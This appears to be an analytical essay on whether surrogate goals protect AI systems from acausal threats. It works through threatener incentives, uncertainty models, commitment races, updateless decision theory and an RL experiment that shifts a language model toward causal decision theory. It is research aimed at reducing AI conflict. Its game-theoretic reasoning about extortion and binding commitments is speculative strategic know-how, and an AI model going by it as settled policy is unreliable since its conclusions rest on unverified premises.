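A surrogate goal protects an AI only if threateners choose to aim at it. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that they will if the AI has concession equivalence and surrogate threats are slightly cheaper to carry out, holding everything else fixed, including the AI's own bargaining policy. When the threatener has no causal contact with the AI, this argument rests on four premises:

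1. The threatener predicts how often the AI would give in to default threats.
2. It predicts that the AI would give in to surrogate threats just as often.
3. Carrying out the surrogate threat would cost it no more.
4. It has no other reason to prefer the default threat.

The Center makes the argument for agents in general, and Baumann has described most of the ways it can fail. Neither works through the case of agents that never make contact, so conclusions about that case have to be inferred from their results.

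A threatener that can't predict how the AI responds to default threats has no reason to expect one to work, so the AI faces at most a few such threats, made by mistake. The defense therefore has to work mainly on threateners that can make this prediction, and whether it does depends on what else they know.

### Whether a threatener that can predict the AI would see its surrogate goal

Suppose Bob is a lone AI and Alice lives in a part of the universe he can never reach. To threaten him, she has to work out what he would do if he expected her to follow through. If she does this by examining his reasoning in detail, she can use the same model of him to predict how he would respond to threats about platinum spheres, the subject of his surrogate goal. That goal affects his responses, so an agent that predicts them well should find the goal too. According to this parity argument, whatever lets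 a distant agent threaten the AI also lets it see the surrogate goal.

The argument builds on Baumann's remark about faithful simulations, but he didn't discuss targets that nobody has observed. Alice hasn't observed a particular Bob she could copy, so she would have to simulate many AIs that might exist, some with surrogate goals and some without. She can plan a different response to each, carrying out the harm if a simulated AI without a surrogate goal refuses and making the sphere if one with the sphere goal refuses. She doesn't have to find out which are real, though she will probably ignore those that are very unlikely to exist.

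The lack of messages even removes one source of error. A target who reads a threat knows what is threatened and may take a harmless threat less seriously. Bob gets no message and has to guess what Alice would do if he refused. If he can't tell whether she has chosen the harmless sphere or the real harm, he can't respond to them differently. If he still judged by his original values, he would give in less often as the sphere became more likely, but if he really minds the two equally, his uncertainty makes no difference.

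The weak point of the parity argument is that predicting the two responses can take very different amounts of knowledge. Alice can guess that an AI with human values would hate suffering, knowing nothing else about it. To learn that it also hates platinum spheres, she has to examine it much more closely, which may not be worthwhile for her. Discovering the goal raises her payoff by only 0.04 per threat with the sphere that lowers her payoff by 3.9, and by 1.2 with the one that lowers it by 1.

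*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate another. It proves that if the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who might be simulated, simulation makes possible outcomes that are better for both. In some other settings, simulation leaves both worse off. Bob and Alice seem to be in the favorable case, since both would gain from the switch and only her doubts about him prevent it. If a detailed simulation costs Alice 4, and she can use the result for every AI of Bob's kind, she recovers that cost after 100 threats with the expensive sphere and after four with the cheap one. A surrogate goal that is barely better for the threatener is therefore a poor choice against threateners for whom detailed simulation is expensive.

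### Threateners that model the AI coarsely

Some threateners will never examine the individual AI. Baumann objects that a surrogate goal held by one agent is nearly useless against them. This objection is probably more serious without contact, because coarse modeling is then the most plausible way to predict anyone.

A coarse Alice's decision depends on the share of AIs like Bob that have the surrogate goal. By the earlier calculation, she threatens the cheap sphere only if that share is at least 82%, and the expensive one only if it is at least 99.5%. Bob can't cause other AIs to adopt the goal, but if he reasons evidentially, his own choice is evidence about what AIs like him choose. Those AIs may include most of the ones that Alice groups with him.

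DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with agents who share their values than with agents who don't. DiGiovanni takes this as a reason to doubt that humans or early AIs should compromise with distant agents who want different things. It is mildly good news for Bob, because the AIs whose choices he needs to match are the ones that share his values, since a threat against his original goal is also a threat against theirs. This is an inference from DiGiovanni's view, and the correlation helps only if the AIs all settle on the same surrogate goal.

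A threatener may also choose to stay coarse, ignoring surrogate goals, for fear of being exploited. Surrogate goals give Alice a reason for this fear. Suppose there is a chance e that Bob has become stubborn only about spheres and gives in to sphere threats just 20% of the time. The expensive sphere is then worth 4.44 − 5.56e to her. If e is above 0.7%, that is less than the 4.4 she gets by staying coarse, so she does better to stay coarse if she can't rule out even such a small chance. With the cheap sphere, she can tolerate a 27% chance.

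People disagree about whether rational agents would ever ignore useful information. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a LessWrong post by Martín Soto, Yudkowsky objected that a rational agent should never need to stay ignorant, unless somebody is willing to lose out to punish it for learning. He said an updateless agent can learn anything and then react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such agents can learn, but saw a difficulty in deciding whether a future action should depend on a particular piece of information. More dependence allows better responses but sometimes invites exploitation, and Soto argued that no general rule can settle when it is worthwhile, because the answer depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If Soto is right, agents with different initial beliefs will treat surrogate goals differently, and some will ignore them.

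Other threateners may fix their plans very early. According to *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, every participant in a universe-wide commitment race knows the advantage of committing before reading anyone else's commitments. A threatener that has already committed to a particular harm can't respond to Bob's goal. But it could have made an exception for targets with surrogate goals, and it would have had a small incentive to do so, the same 0.04 or 1.2 per threat.

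A threatener that ignores the sphere leaves Bob unprotected but no worse off than before.

### Choosing a surrogate goal that strangers would recognize

Bob can tell his neighbors about the platinum sphere, so with them it doesn't matter that his choice of surrogate goal is arbitrary. It matters with Alice because she has to find the goal by reasoning or by examining a model of him. She also has to be able to violate the goal where she is.

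The sphere does badly on both counts. A goal about spheres in Bob's own region is useless, because Alice can't put one there. He would have to mind spheres anywhere, but a large enough universe contains platinum spheres of every size, including some made as ornaments rather than threats. He could avoid this by minding only the ones that result from threats, as in Baumann's dormant version. Platinum may also be worthless where Alice lives, or impossible to get. Without contact, Bob doesn't know his threateners' circumstances, so he needs from the start Baumann's rule that assigns a surrogate to each set of circumstances.

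The burned money in the language-model experiment suggests a possible surrogate goal. Bob could object to a threatener destroying some of its own resources when he refuses its demand. Any agent that can carry out a threat has resources to destroy, and it can destroy slightly less than it would have used to carry out the real harm. This is harmless by Bob's original values, unless he valued what the threatener would have done with those resources.

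Alice can destroy the same amount of resources that she would have spent hurting Bob, but that doesn't settle how much Bob should mind. By spending 4, she can hurt him by 40. A threatener with better technology might be able to hurt him by 400 with the same 4, so Bob would have to mind that threatener's destroyed resources ten times as much. He could define the goal as caring about destroyed resources exactly as much as the harm they would have been used to cause. He would then need to know what each threatener can do, but he needs to know that to respond sensibly to default threats anyway.

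Baumann's distance-preserving map adds a further condition. If d measures how different two goals are, and s assigns a surrogate to each original goal, the map should satisfy

d(s(g), s(h)) = d(g, h)

for any two original goals g and h. If every agent chose burned resources as its surrogate, all of these distances would be zero. An extortionist who burned resources to put pressure on an AI that cares about animals would also put pressure on a civilization that only cares about paperclips. That civilization would end up making concessions to threats that it would previously have ignored. If each agent instead chose its own random number as a label for its surrogate, the distances would be too large. Two AIs that both care about animals would have unrelated surrogates, and Alice could frighten both of them at once only by threatening the animals.

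Combining the two ideas comes close to what Baumann asks for. The threatener burns the resources it would have used to cause the harm and leaves a record of that harm. Each agent minds the burning as much as it would have minded the recorded harm, so the burning bothers everyone the harm would have bothered and no one else. The record has to be a brief description, because a detailed simulation of suffering might itself be suffering. This construction is an inference from Baumann's condition and the experiment, and neither source proposes it.

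The rule still has to occur to everyone. Baumann suggests that agents who can't communicate may need a Schelling point, or focal point. "Destroy what you would have spent" is at least simple enough to be one, and an agent could work it out without knowing anything specific about Bob. But a distant civilization might find some other rule equally obvious. A reader of *Acausal Normalcy* recommends treating one's own values as one sample among countless when guessing how values are distributed across the universe, and it seems wise to treat one's sense of what is obvious the same way.

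Agents may still be tempted to pick an unusual surrogate instead of following the shared map. Baumann adds that a common surrogate might be better if the agents who share it are powerful enough to prohibit threats against it. Prohibiting threats is harder when the agents can't reach the threatener, so they have more reason to pick an unusual one.

Baumann also considers an indirect surrogate goal, in which Bob declares that he cares about whatever surrogate he would choose if he could work out all the details. Bob would then not need to solve these problems himself. However, Alice cannot threaten a goal that could be anything, so she would have to work out the ideal surrogate or go back to threatening Bob's original goal. An indirect surrogate might work against a distant superintelligence that models Bob in detail, but it is the worst choice against one that models him coarsely.

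### How much Bob must concede when costs are uncertain

However well Bob chooses, Alice may judge the surrogate a worse target than the original. In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, Baumann models a threatener who isn't sure how vulnerable the target is. Let Xᵢ be her estimate of the initial goal's vulnerability and Xₛ her estimate of the surrogate's. Vulnerability covers how much the target cares, how costly the threat is to carry out, and anything else that affects how attractive the threat is. If U(x) is the threatener's utility from threatening someone with vulnerability x, she chooses the surrogate only if

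E[U(Xₛ)] > E[U(Xᵢ)].

If U is linear, the surrogate just has to look more vulnerable on average. Otherwise her attitude to risk matters as well. Baumann supposes that both estimates are lognormal, which is plausible if vulnerability is the product of many independent factors, with parameters μ and σ². If U(x) = xᵃ for some positive a, the condition becomes

μₛ + aσₛ²/2 > μᵢ + aσᵢ²/2.

If U(x) = 1 − 1/x, it becomes

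μₛ − σₛ²/2 > μᵢ − σᵢ²/2.

Under this second function, the threatener does very badly if she picks a target with almost no vulnerability, and gains little if the target is more vulnerable than necessary. Uncertainty about the surrogate therefore makes it a less attractive target, and Bob has to compensate by making it more vulnerable.

Suppose Alice knows exactly how vulnerable Bob's original goal is and is uncertain only about the surrogate. Baumann's conditions then imply that the surrogate has to look more vulnerable on average by at least these factors:

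| Alice's uncertainty about the surrogate (σₛ) | U(x) = x | U(x) = xᵃ, with a close to 0 | U(x) = 1 − 1/x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.13 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.65 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 | 55 |

A threatener who likes risk would accept a surrogate that looks less vulnerable than the original. With U(x) = x² and σₛ = 1, a factor of 0.61 is enough. But Bob doesn't know what kind of threatener he faces, and a surrogate attractive enough for the most cautious one gives the rest much more than they need to accept it.

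Baumann thinks the target can probably influence μₛ more easily than σₛ, since σₛ measures the threatener's uncertainty. Influencing σₛ is even harder without contact. A target could ordinarily reduce the threatener's uncertainty by allowing an inspection, but a distant threatener can learn only what it can work out for itself. Baumann also assumes that both sides know how uncertain the threatener is, which an AI wouldn't know about a threatener it can't contact. He isn't sure that real situations would involve utility functions that produce such strong trade-offs.

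In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann models a threatener, Alice, who demands R from Bob. If he gives in, he gets −R and she gets R. If he refuses, she can carry out the threat, which gives him −T and her θ, or do nothing, which gives both of them 0. Only Alice knows θ. She follows through only if θ is at least 0, so Bob gives in if R is less than T times the probability that θ is at least 0.

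Baumann suggests that θ could be positive because carrying out threats earns the threatener a reputation. A distant threatener probably gets no such benefit, since its targets can't see what it does. It would need some other reason to follow through, such as a policy it chose in advance.

With a surrogate goal, Alice gets θₒ from carrying out a threat against the original goal and θₛ from one against the surrogate. She threatens the surrogate when θₛ > θₒ. If p is the chance that she carries out a threat, the surrogate improves Bob's expected payoff by

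p · T · P(θₛ > θₒ).

The cost is a weaker bargaining position, because a threatener who loses less by following through can hold out for more. Baumann estimates this cost with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If carrying out the threat costs Alice C, and α between 0 and 1 measures how credible the threat is, the solution is R = α(T − C)/2. Making the threat cheaper by some amount therefore raises the payment by α/2 times that amount. Bob's expected bargaining loss is

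α · E[(θₛ − θₒ)⁺] / 2,

where (x)⁺ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

In Baumann's example, θₒ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and θₛ with mean μ and variance 1. The surrogate deflects Alice with probability Φ(μ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For Bob, p is 0.4 and T is 40, so pT is the familiar 16. Setting α to 1 gives:

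| How much cheaper the surrogate threat is on average (μ) | Chance of deflection | Bob's gain | Bob's bargaining loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.0 | 0.3 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 76% | 12.2 | 0.6 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 92% | 14.7 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 98% | 15.7 | 1.5 | 14.2 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 16.0 | 2.0 | 14.0 |

Bob does best with a discount of about 3, and he loses less than 2 of the possible 16 to uncertainty. If Alice's costs varied ten times as much, he could gain at most about 6.2. This second case is more worrying for a lone AI, because its threateners might live in almost any physical and social conditions.

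Baumann concludes that there may be no surrogate worth adopting, depending on T, p and α. But if T is large, he thinks the gain from avoiding very bad outcomes could still outweigh the drawbacks.

In the model, the surrogate goal is perfectly credible. The model also leaves out a benefit of distance. A fighter might prefer a punch to a tap because it weakens the opponent, but Alice can't weaken Bob by hurting things in her own region, so she has no such reason to prefer the default threat. As with Bob's relatives, however, she may still prefer it if many distant agents share his original goal but not his surrogate goal.

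### When extra threats cancel the benefit

Baumann's second model keeps the number of threats fixed, but a surrogate that is easier to violate may also attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. Bob gains 16 from each deflected threat and loses 6 from each extra one, so the defense is worthwhile only if it attracts fewer than 16/6, or about 2.7, extra threats for each one it deflects.

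The limit depends on how often he gives in. If he gives in with probability q, each deflected threat saves him 40(1 − q) on average and he loses 10q to each extra one, so he breaks even at 4(1 − q)/q extra threats for each deflected one. At q = 0.3 that is about 9, and at q = 0.9 it is less than half of one. An agent that nearly always gives in should be wary of surrogate goals, because few threats against it are carried out anyway and it loses a lot to each new threatener.

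If some threateners ignore the sphere, Bob can afford fewer extra threats for each threat he used to face:

| Share of existing threats deflected | Extra threats Bob can afford per existing threat |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 0.27 |

Bob may still prefer the more generous surrogate, even if it attracts more threats. Suppose the expensive sphere deflects 20% of threats and attracts no new ones, while the cheap sphere deflects 80% but doubles the number of threats. The expensive sphere saves Bob 3.2 per original threat. The cheap one saves him 12.8 through deflection but loses him 6 through the extra threats, for a net saving of 6.8. If it tripled the number of threats, it would save him only 0.8.

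Extra threats would come from agents who would lose too much by carrying out the real harm. When Bob gives in 60% of the time, a threat is profitable only if the threatener would lose less than 15 by carrying it out. Baumann notes that creating the sphere may be more attractive than murder because death threats are illegal. If distant civilizations dislike cruelty or have norms against it, extra threats could arise in the same way on a much larger scale. A civilization that would never torture animals might see little wrong with threatening to make a platinum sphere.

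Burned resources have an advantage here if Bob minds them only as much as the harm the same spending would have bought. A civilization that counts the real harm as a cost of 20, including its scruples, would have to burn nearly 20 to frighten Bob as much, so it would lose money on the threat. Only threateners whose cost is close to the limit of 15 would be newly tempted. But Bob has to estimate the scruples of civilizations he has never seen, and if he overestimates how willing they are to do harm, he will pay agents that were never dangerous.

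An ordinary target could count the threats it received and drop a surrogate goal that attracted too many. Acausal threats are never delivered, so a lone AI gets no such feedback and has to rely on its initial estimate of how many threats the surrogate will attract.

The estimate matters less for the most serious threats. If Bob would lose 4,000 instead of 40 when a threat is executed, and he still gave in 60% of the time, he would break even at about 267 extra threats for each deflected one. He would probably give in more often to such a threat, which lowers the number, but it is still about 44 at q = 0.9. An AI that worries mainly about extreme suffering could accept much more extortion for a modest chance of deflecting the worst threats.

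### Whether distant agents could supply the other half of a renegotiation

A surrogate goal needs only one party to adopt something new. Alice only has to notice the goal and follow her own interests.

Renegotiation requires more of Alice, because the programs DiGiovanni and colleagues describe help only if both sides have one and propose a common fallback. Without contact, Bob would have to predict that Alice has such a program and guess which fallback it proposes.

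Perhaps similar reasoning could lead them both to the same program. Evidential cooperation in large worlds, the current name for the multiverse-wide cooperation that Oesterheld proposed, extends the reasoning of the letter game to agents in distant parts of the universe. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats it as a bargaining problem among n players in separate universes. Each player has a type t, which consists of its values and its circumstances, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that a player of type t gives to any other player being of type t′. Let α be a strategy for every type, and u with subscripts t′ and t the utility that a player of type t′ produces for a player of type t. A player of type t expects

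EUₜ(α) = uₜ,ₜ(αₜ) + (n − 1) Σ p(t′ | t) · uₜ′,ₜ(αₜ′),

where the sum runs over all types t′.

When n is large, what a player produces in its own universe is negligible compared with what everyone else produces. A compromise is good for type t if t gains more from other types' cooperation than it loses from its own type's cooperation, with each type weighted by how common t thinks it is.

Bob and Alice's situation only roughly fits this model, which contains no conditional threats. Suppose the compromise is that threateners use harmless substitutes, while AIs like Bob keep giving in 60% of the time instead of dropping to 20%. Each threatener that does its part then raises the payoff of Bob's type by 16, and each AI that does its part lowers that payoff by 4. Suppose also that there are no other types and each threatener makes one threat. If Bob thinks a fraction p of the other players are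 threateners, the compromise is good for him when 16p > 4(1 − p), so p must be above one fifth. Threateners benefit at any p, since they gain from Bob's concessions and lose slightly less by using the substitutes.

Treutlein argues that these same probabilities can include uncertainty about whether other players reason similarly enough. So p should count only threateners whose decisions are linked to Bob's, and if DiGiovanni is right about correlation, there may be very few of them. In that case, Bob could coordinate much more easily with other targets than with the agents that threaten them.

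Gains from cooperation can also shrink quickly as the other type becomes less likely. In one of Treutlein's examples, two types have equal resources, and each type's utility grows with the square root of what players spend on it. If each player thinks others are equally likely to be either type, cooperation improves everyone's expected utility by about 41%. The improvement falls to about 5% if the probability of the other type is one quarter, and to about 0.6% if it is one tenth. The gains shrink more slowly with logarithmic utility.

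Treutlein proves that cooperation is possible in principle. If a player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each universe, then in an ordinary equilibrium of this model each player ignores the others and pursues its own values. A dependency equilibrium is a joint belief about everyone's actions under which each player's action has the highest expected utility, conditional on the player choosing it. Every improvement on an ordinary equilibrium that leaves nobody worse off is a dependency equilibrium. So Bob and Alice could both switch to harmless substitutes, but the theorem also allows many other arrangements and doesn't determine which one they would choose.

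Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution as a possible Schelling point, which requires a view about what would happen without a deal. Everyone might pursue their own values, or the fallback might be the "threat point", where each player chooses its fallback to improve its bargaining position. Treutlein shows that using the threat point can leave players worse off than an ordinary equilibrium, so an AI that tried to cooperate with threateners on those terms could do worse than one that ignored them. Treutlein thinks coercion shouldn't be relevant to this kind of cooperation, because nobody makes explicit threats, but allows that it might be. The model also allows a group of players to split off and cooperate among themselves, as targets would if they converged on a shared surrogate goal.

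The link between Bob and Alice may also weaken as she learns more about him. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a LessWrong post about common objections to the idea, notes that agents in classic acausal trade usually want to verify that the other side is cooperating, while evidential cooperators don't. It tentatively suggests that learning a lot about one's partner helps acausal trade but hurts evidential cooperation. If Alice has simulated Bob in enough detail to know his answer, her own choice gives her no further evidence about it. She can then rely on checking his program, but not on their similarity. Treutlein sees no principled distinction between the two kinds of cooperation, so a partial link may survive, but nobody has shown how strong it would be.

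Bob could still use a renegotiation program alongside his surrogate goal. The program would hurt him only if some distant agents treat renegotiators more harshly than they treat others, and the coarse threateners who ignore his surrogate goal are the most likely to do so.

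## Whether the defense must be adopted before the AI reflects

In the examples so far, Bob had his surrogate goal before he thought hard about Alice. A real AI would still be working out how to bargain and what else might exist in the universe, so it could easily discover a threat before it had a defense. Some researchers think the order matters a great deal because of a problem called a commitment race.

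### Commitment races

In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself before the other does, or before it learns what the other has done. In the game of Chicken, the driver who first throws the steering wheel out the window wins, because the other then has to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who judge actions only by their expected consequences are prone to such races. They will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they will give in to credible threats because they don't care how a threat came about. A concern for reputation usually restrains both tendencies, but may not when the stakes are very high.

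The danger is that both sides commit before either has learned what the other has done. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each modify themselves to punish bullies severely but disagree slightly about what bullying is. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose the AIs, A and B, are dividing 100 units of a resource, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 66.7 and B 33.3. If A has bound itself to fight for 66.7 and B for 50, they both claim the same 16.7 units, and neither thinks it is being aggressive.

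When AIs can meet, clock time matters because it affects what each can learn about the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, with a delay before either can check what the other has locked in. Each could promise to back down if the other has made an incompatible commitment. But it may fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more, and so prefer to commit unconditionally.

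Alice and Bob share no clock, so "first" can't refer to clock time, and Kokotajlo says that it doesn't even in ordinary races. Each agent learns about the others on its own timeline, and each choice it makes accommodates the commitments it has learned about by then. Bob is therefore ahead of Alice if he commits before he has worked out what she is committed to, even if she lived a billion years earlier. Each can be ahead of the other in this sense, and then their commitments may clash.

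Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining makes the race more intense. Distant agents who can work out Bob's thoughts will act on them, so he can't bluff, and he is under constant pressure to commit before he thinks further. Kokotajlo thinks commitment races might be a big problem, especially if acausal trade is real.

### The case for adopting the surrogate goal first

Oesterheld recommends that an agent adopt its surrogate goal before deciding whether to make other commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the same reason that applied to Bob's refusals. An agent that already minds the spheres doesn't want to provoke sphere threats by bargaining harder, while one that finds the spheres harmless loses nothing by doing so. The order matters even more if counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence, because an agent that finds the spheres harmless can meet that condition only by ignoring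 its own interests.

Learning can also hurt an agent that hasn't yet committed itself. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a distant machine will make either strawberry or vanilla cake, and two agents who reason alike will each control part of its output. Each can send one portion to itself or 1.2 portions to the other. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite preference. Suppose they consider the two flavors equally likely and, before they know which it is, both commit to sending all the cake to whoever likes it more. That agent gets 2.2 portions worth 2 each, and the other gets nothing, so each expects 2.2. If they both kept their own cake, each would expect only 1.5. But if they learn that the flavor is vanilla before they commit, agent 1 will refuse the deal, because it would get nothing from it and 1 by keeping its own cake.

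Oesterheld concludes that agents should become updateless before they encounter information like this. He also warns that some research, such as investigating whether a compromise benefits the agent, can do harm if the agent hasn't bound itself first.

A lone AI could be harmed by working out that a particular threatener exists and what it has committed to do. Until then, a surrogate goal is insurance against threateners in general. Afterward, the AI may find that the threatener has committed to causing a real harm, with no exception for surrogate goals. The threatener might also stop modeling the AI as soon as it has seen how the AI reacts to the threat. If the AI adopts the goal only at a later step in its reasoning, the version the threatener modeled didn't have it.

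A causal reasoner's reasons for adopting a surrogate goal depend on when others form their model of the reasoner. Oesterheld imagines a predictor who will copy an agent tonight and have the copies play the letter game tomorrow. A causal reasoner should commit today to cooperating, because the copies will inherit only commitments made before the copying. The same reasoning would lead a causal Bob to adopt his surrogate goal before his neighbors scan him.

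If Bob is a causal reasoner, he cannot influence Alice however early he acts, because nothing he does causes her picture of him. She therefore gives him no reason to adopt a surrogate goal, but he also has little to fear from her unless he might be in a simulation. He becomes a target if further thought convinces him that his choices are evidence about hers. An AI that starts as a causal reasoner would therefore need its defense by the time it changes its mind about decision theory, which could happen quite early in its reflection.

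### What a threatener would predict under each order

Suppose Bob makes two binding decisions, one to dislike a platinum sphere as much as his own death and the other about how often to give in to threats. Before he thought of spheres, he would have given in 60% of the time.

If he adopts the goal first, then by his new values he loses 40 if he refuses, whether Alice then makes a sphere or kills him. The reasoning that led him to 60% still applies, so he settles on 60% for both kinds of threat. Alice predicts this and threatens to make the sphere, which is worth slightly more to her.

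If he fixes his refusal policy first, he doesn't yet care about spheres and expects that adopting the surrogate goal will redirect threats toward them. Refusing threats therefore seems almost harmless to him. Suppose he commits to giving in to only 20% of all threats. After he adopts the surrogate goal, he cares about the spheres but can no longer change the policy. Alice predicts that he will give in only 20% of the time and finds that neither threat is worth making.

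| | Goal first | Refusal policy first |
|---|---|---|
| What an executed sphere threat would cost Bob, by his values when he sets the policy | 40 | 0 |
| How often Alice predicts he will give in | 60% | 20% |
| What she does if she responds to that prediction | Threatens the sphere | Makes no threat |
| Bob's expected loss to her, by U | 6 | 0 |
| Bob's expected loss, by U, to a threatener who threatens his life regardless | 22 | 34 |

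Fixing the refusal policy first looks better for Bob if nearly every threatener responds to the policy it predicts. But some will threaten his life regardless, because they model him too coarsely to notice his policy or because they committed to the threat before working it out. If these threateners are equally common under both orders, fixing the refusal policy first is worse for Bob once they make up more than a third of all threateners.

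Threateners who ignore the sphere would probably be more common if Bob refuses first than if he adopts the goal first. When Bob refuses, Alice loses the 4.4 she used to expect, so agents like her have a reason to commit before they look at his policy. They don't have that reason if he adopts the goal first. Suppose a tenth of threateners would ignore the sphere in any case. Bob then loses 7.6 per threat if he adopts the goal first, and more than that if he refuses first and at least 23% of threateners end up threatening his life. Refusing first would therefore be worse for Bob if it provoked about one threatener in eight into committing early.

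The same reasoning supports Baumann's advice to adopt a surrogate goal before any threatener-hostile measure.

Adopting the goal first doesn't completely remove the temptation, because Bob still uses his original values to decide how much he will mind the spheres. If he chose 15 instead of 40, he would give in to sphere threats less often. But Alice would predict that too, and she would go back to threatening his life unless sphere threats worked at least 59.7% of the time.

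### Whether an updateless agent needs to adopt anything

An updateless agent might not need to adopt the defense before it reflects. Oesterheld illustrates updateless choice with a game called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, a causal or evidential reasoner keeps the $100, but an updateless agent pays because, before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

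The updateless agent pays even if it never promised to. Likewise, an updateless Bob takes sphere threats seriously whenever that is the best policy by his original values, as Baumann expects. So even if Bob first thinks of surrogate goals after thinking of Alice, he could still act as if he had adopted one at the start. Alice would predict this and treat him accordingly.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "best policy", because a policy is best only relative to some set of beliefs. In the coin game, paying is the best policy only if the agent initially thought heads had more than about a 1% chance. An agent that started out almost certain of tails keeps its money.

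Now suppose an updateless Bob gives in to 60% of death threats and is deciding whether to do the same for sphere threats or refuse them all. Let h be the chance, by his initial beliefs, that Alice would respond to the refusals by going back to threatening his life. His expected loss per sphere threat is 6 if he gives in at the same rate and 22h if he refuses, because he loses nothing when Alice only makes a sphere. He should therefore give in only if h is above 27%. Two updateless Bobs with identical values would choose opposite policies if one started with h at 20% and the other at 35%, and only the second would be protected from an Alice who can tell them apart.

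Any sensible estimate of h requires thinking about threateners, which is the reflection the defense was supposed to precede. If Bob judges his policy by the beliefs he held before this thinking, his h may be little more than a guess. If he uses later beliefs, he may already have learned something that makes paying Alice, or defying her, look best. Kokotajlo similarly argues that real agents can't foresee every logical consequence of what they know, so they have to decide how long to think about game theory before they commit to anything.

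Kokotajlo also describes becoming updateless as making a whole set of commitments at once, and the Center on Long-Term Risk treats the decision to follow UDT as a commitment. On this view, an AI still faces the timing problem when it becomes updateless. Oesterheld's ordering would then seem to put the surrogate goal before the AI becomes updateless too.

The best-known argument for being updateless is that an agent would have committed to it in advance. Oesterheld mentions other justifications that don't depend on an earlier commitment, though he considers them more complicated and less well established. If one of them is right, an AI could become updateless late and still disregard what it had already learned, but it would have to choose which earlier beliefs to judge from.

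### What current models think about decision theory

An AI that isn't updateless can't use this alternative, so it matters what decision theory future AIs will follow. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* provides some early evidence. The researchers repeatedly had Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot, play a game against a copy of itself. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

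The training reinforced answers whose average score against the other answers in their group would be above the group's average. If a fraction x of the others cooperate, a cooperator scores x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1, and a defector scores 2x. The defector always scores 1 more, so the training favors defection, even though a group that always cooperated would do better than one that always defected.

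After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory when asked directly. The model also answered the 130 questions about attitudes in DTBench, a set of test questions by Oesterheld and others. Each answer was scored as agreeing with evidential decision theory, causal decision theory, both or neither. On 24 questions, the model moved from the evidential answer to the causal one, and on two it moved the other way.

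The effect depended on the wording. The model never agreed in 20 attempts before training that cooperating with a copy is irrational, but it agreed 18 times after training. When asked whether the forum LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same game, it never agreed before or after training. The researchers think it is very unlikely that a company would train a model in games exactly like these. They think a weaker version of the effect is possible in ordinary training with many agents, but they have no good estimate of its size.

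For comparison, they asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, and each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. Under this theory, a close relative of UDT, an agent chooses as if it were also deciding what every copy or accurate model of it will do. Newer versions of all these models have since come out, and a model's stated preference is only weak evidence of what it would do under threat. Still, the answers suggest that these models would not dismiss a distant threatener just because they have no causal connection to it.

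The Center on Long-Term Risk cites an argument by Cooper and colleagues that attitudes toward decision theory don't correct themselves. If so, whether later AIs have reason to use SPIs could depend on the views of earlier AIs, or of the people who built them, even if nobody deliberately fixed those views. For example, Oesterheld (2019) notes that causal and evidential decision theory would each advise an agent to change itself in slightly different ways. As the copying example shows, an agent that follows causal decision theory would bind itself to cooperate with copies made from its future self. But it would see no reason to cooperate with agents elsewhere in the universe, so its modified version would still ignore them.

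An AI with the wrong decision theory may never get evidence of its mistake from the results of its choices, because it judges those results by the same theory. A false belief about physics, by contrast, will eventually lead to a failed prediction. Evidence is particularly unlikely in the case of acausal threats, because nobody can observe their results.

### Whether capable AIs would find the defense unaided

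An AI clever enough to face acausal threats may also be clever enough to think of surrogate goals. The Center agrees that AIs will probably use SPIs without anyone's help, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. The Center is unsure whether general progress in AI will produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. An AI might also think of SPIs only after a conflict has begun.

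*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that intelligence alone is enough. Greater abilities help with problems posed by nature, where agents agree on what they want and need only the means to get it. But bargaining problems are posed by other agents, whose abilities grow too, and nothing obviously guarantees that these problems disappear as everyone gets smarter. The post describes SPIs as the closest thing to a guarantee, but not a sure one.

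Kokotajlo adds that the race itself encourages AIs to commit too early. Each AI would benefit from learning more before it commits, but it also has a reason to commit while others are still learning about it. So an AI may commit before it becomes wiser than its designers.

This pressure to commit early might be weaker than it sounds when Bob has no contact with the threatener, because he has no fixed deadline. He could think about surrogate goals for a thousand years, as long as he didn't work out what any particular threatener had committed to. But he can hardly choose a good surrogate without asking what threateners would want and what they could do, and an AI with a powerful imagination might find a specific threatener while answering. Whether an AI can think about threateners in general without working out a particular one's commitments is an open question, and the case for adopting the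 goal very early largely depends on it.

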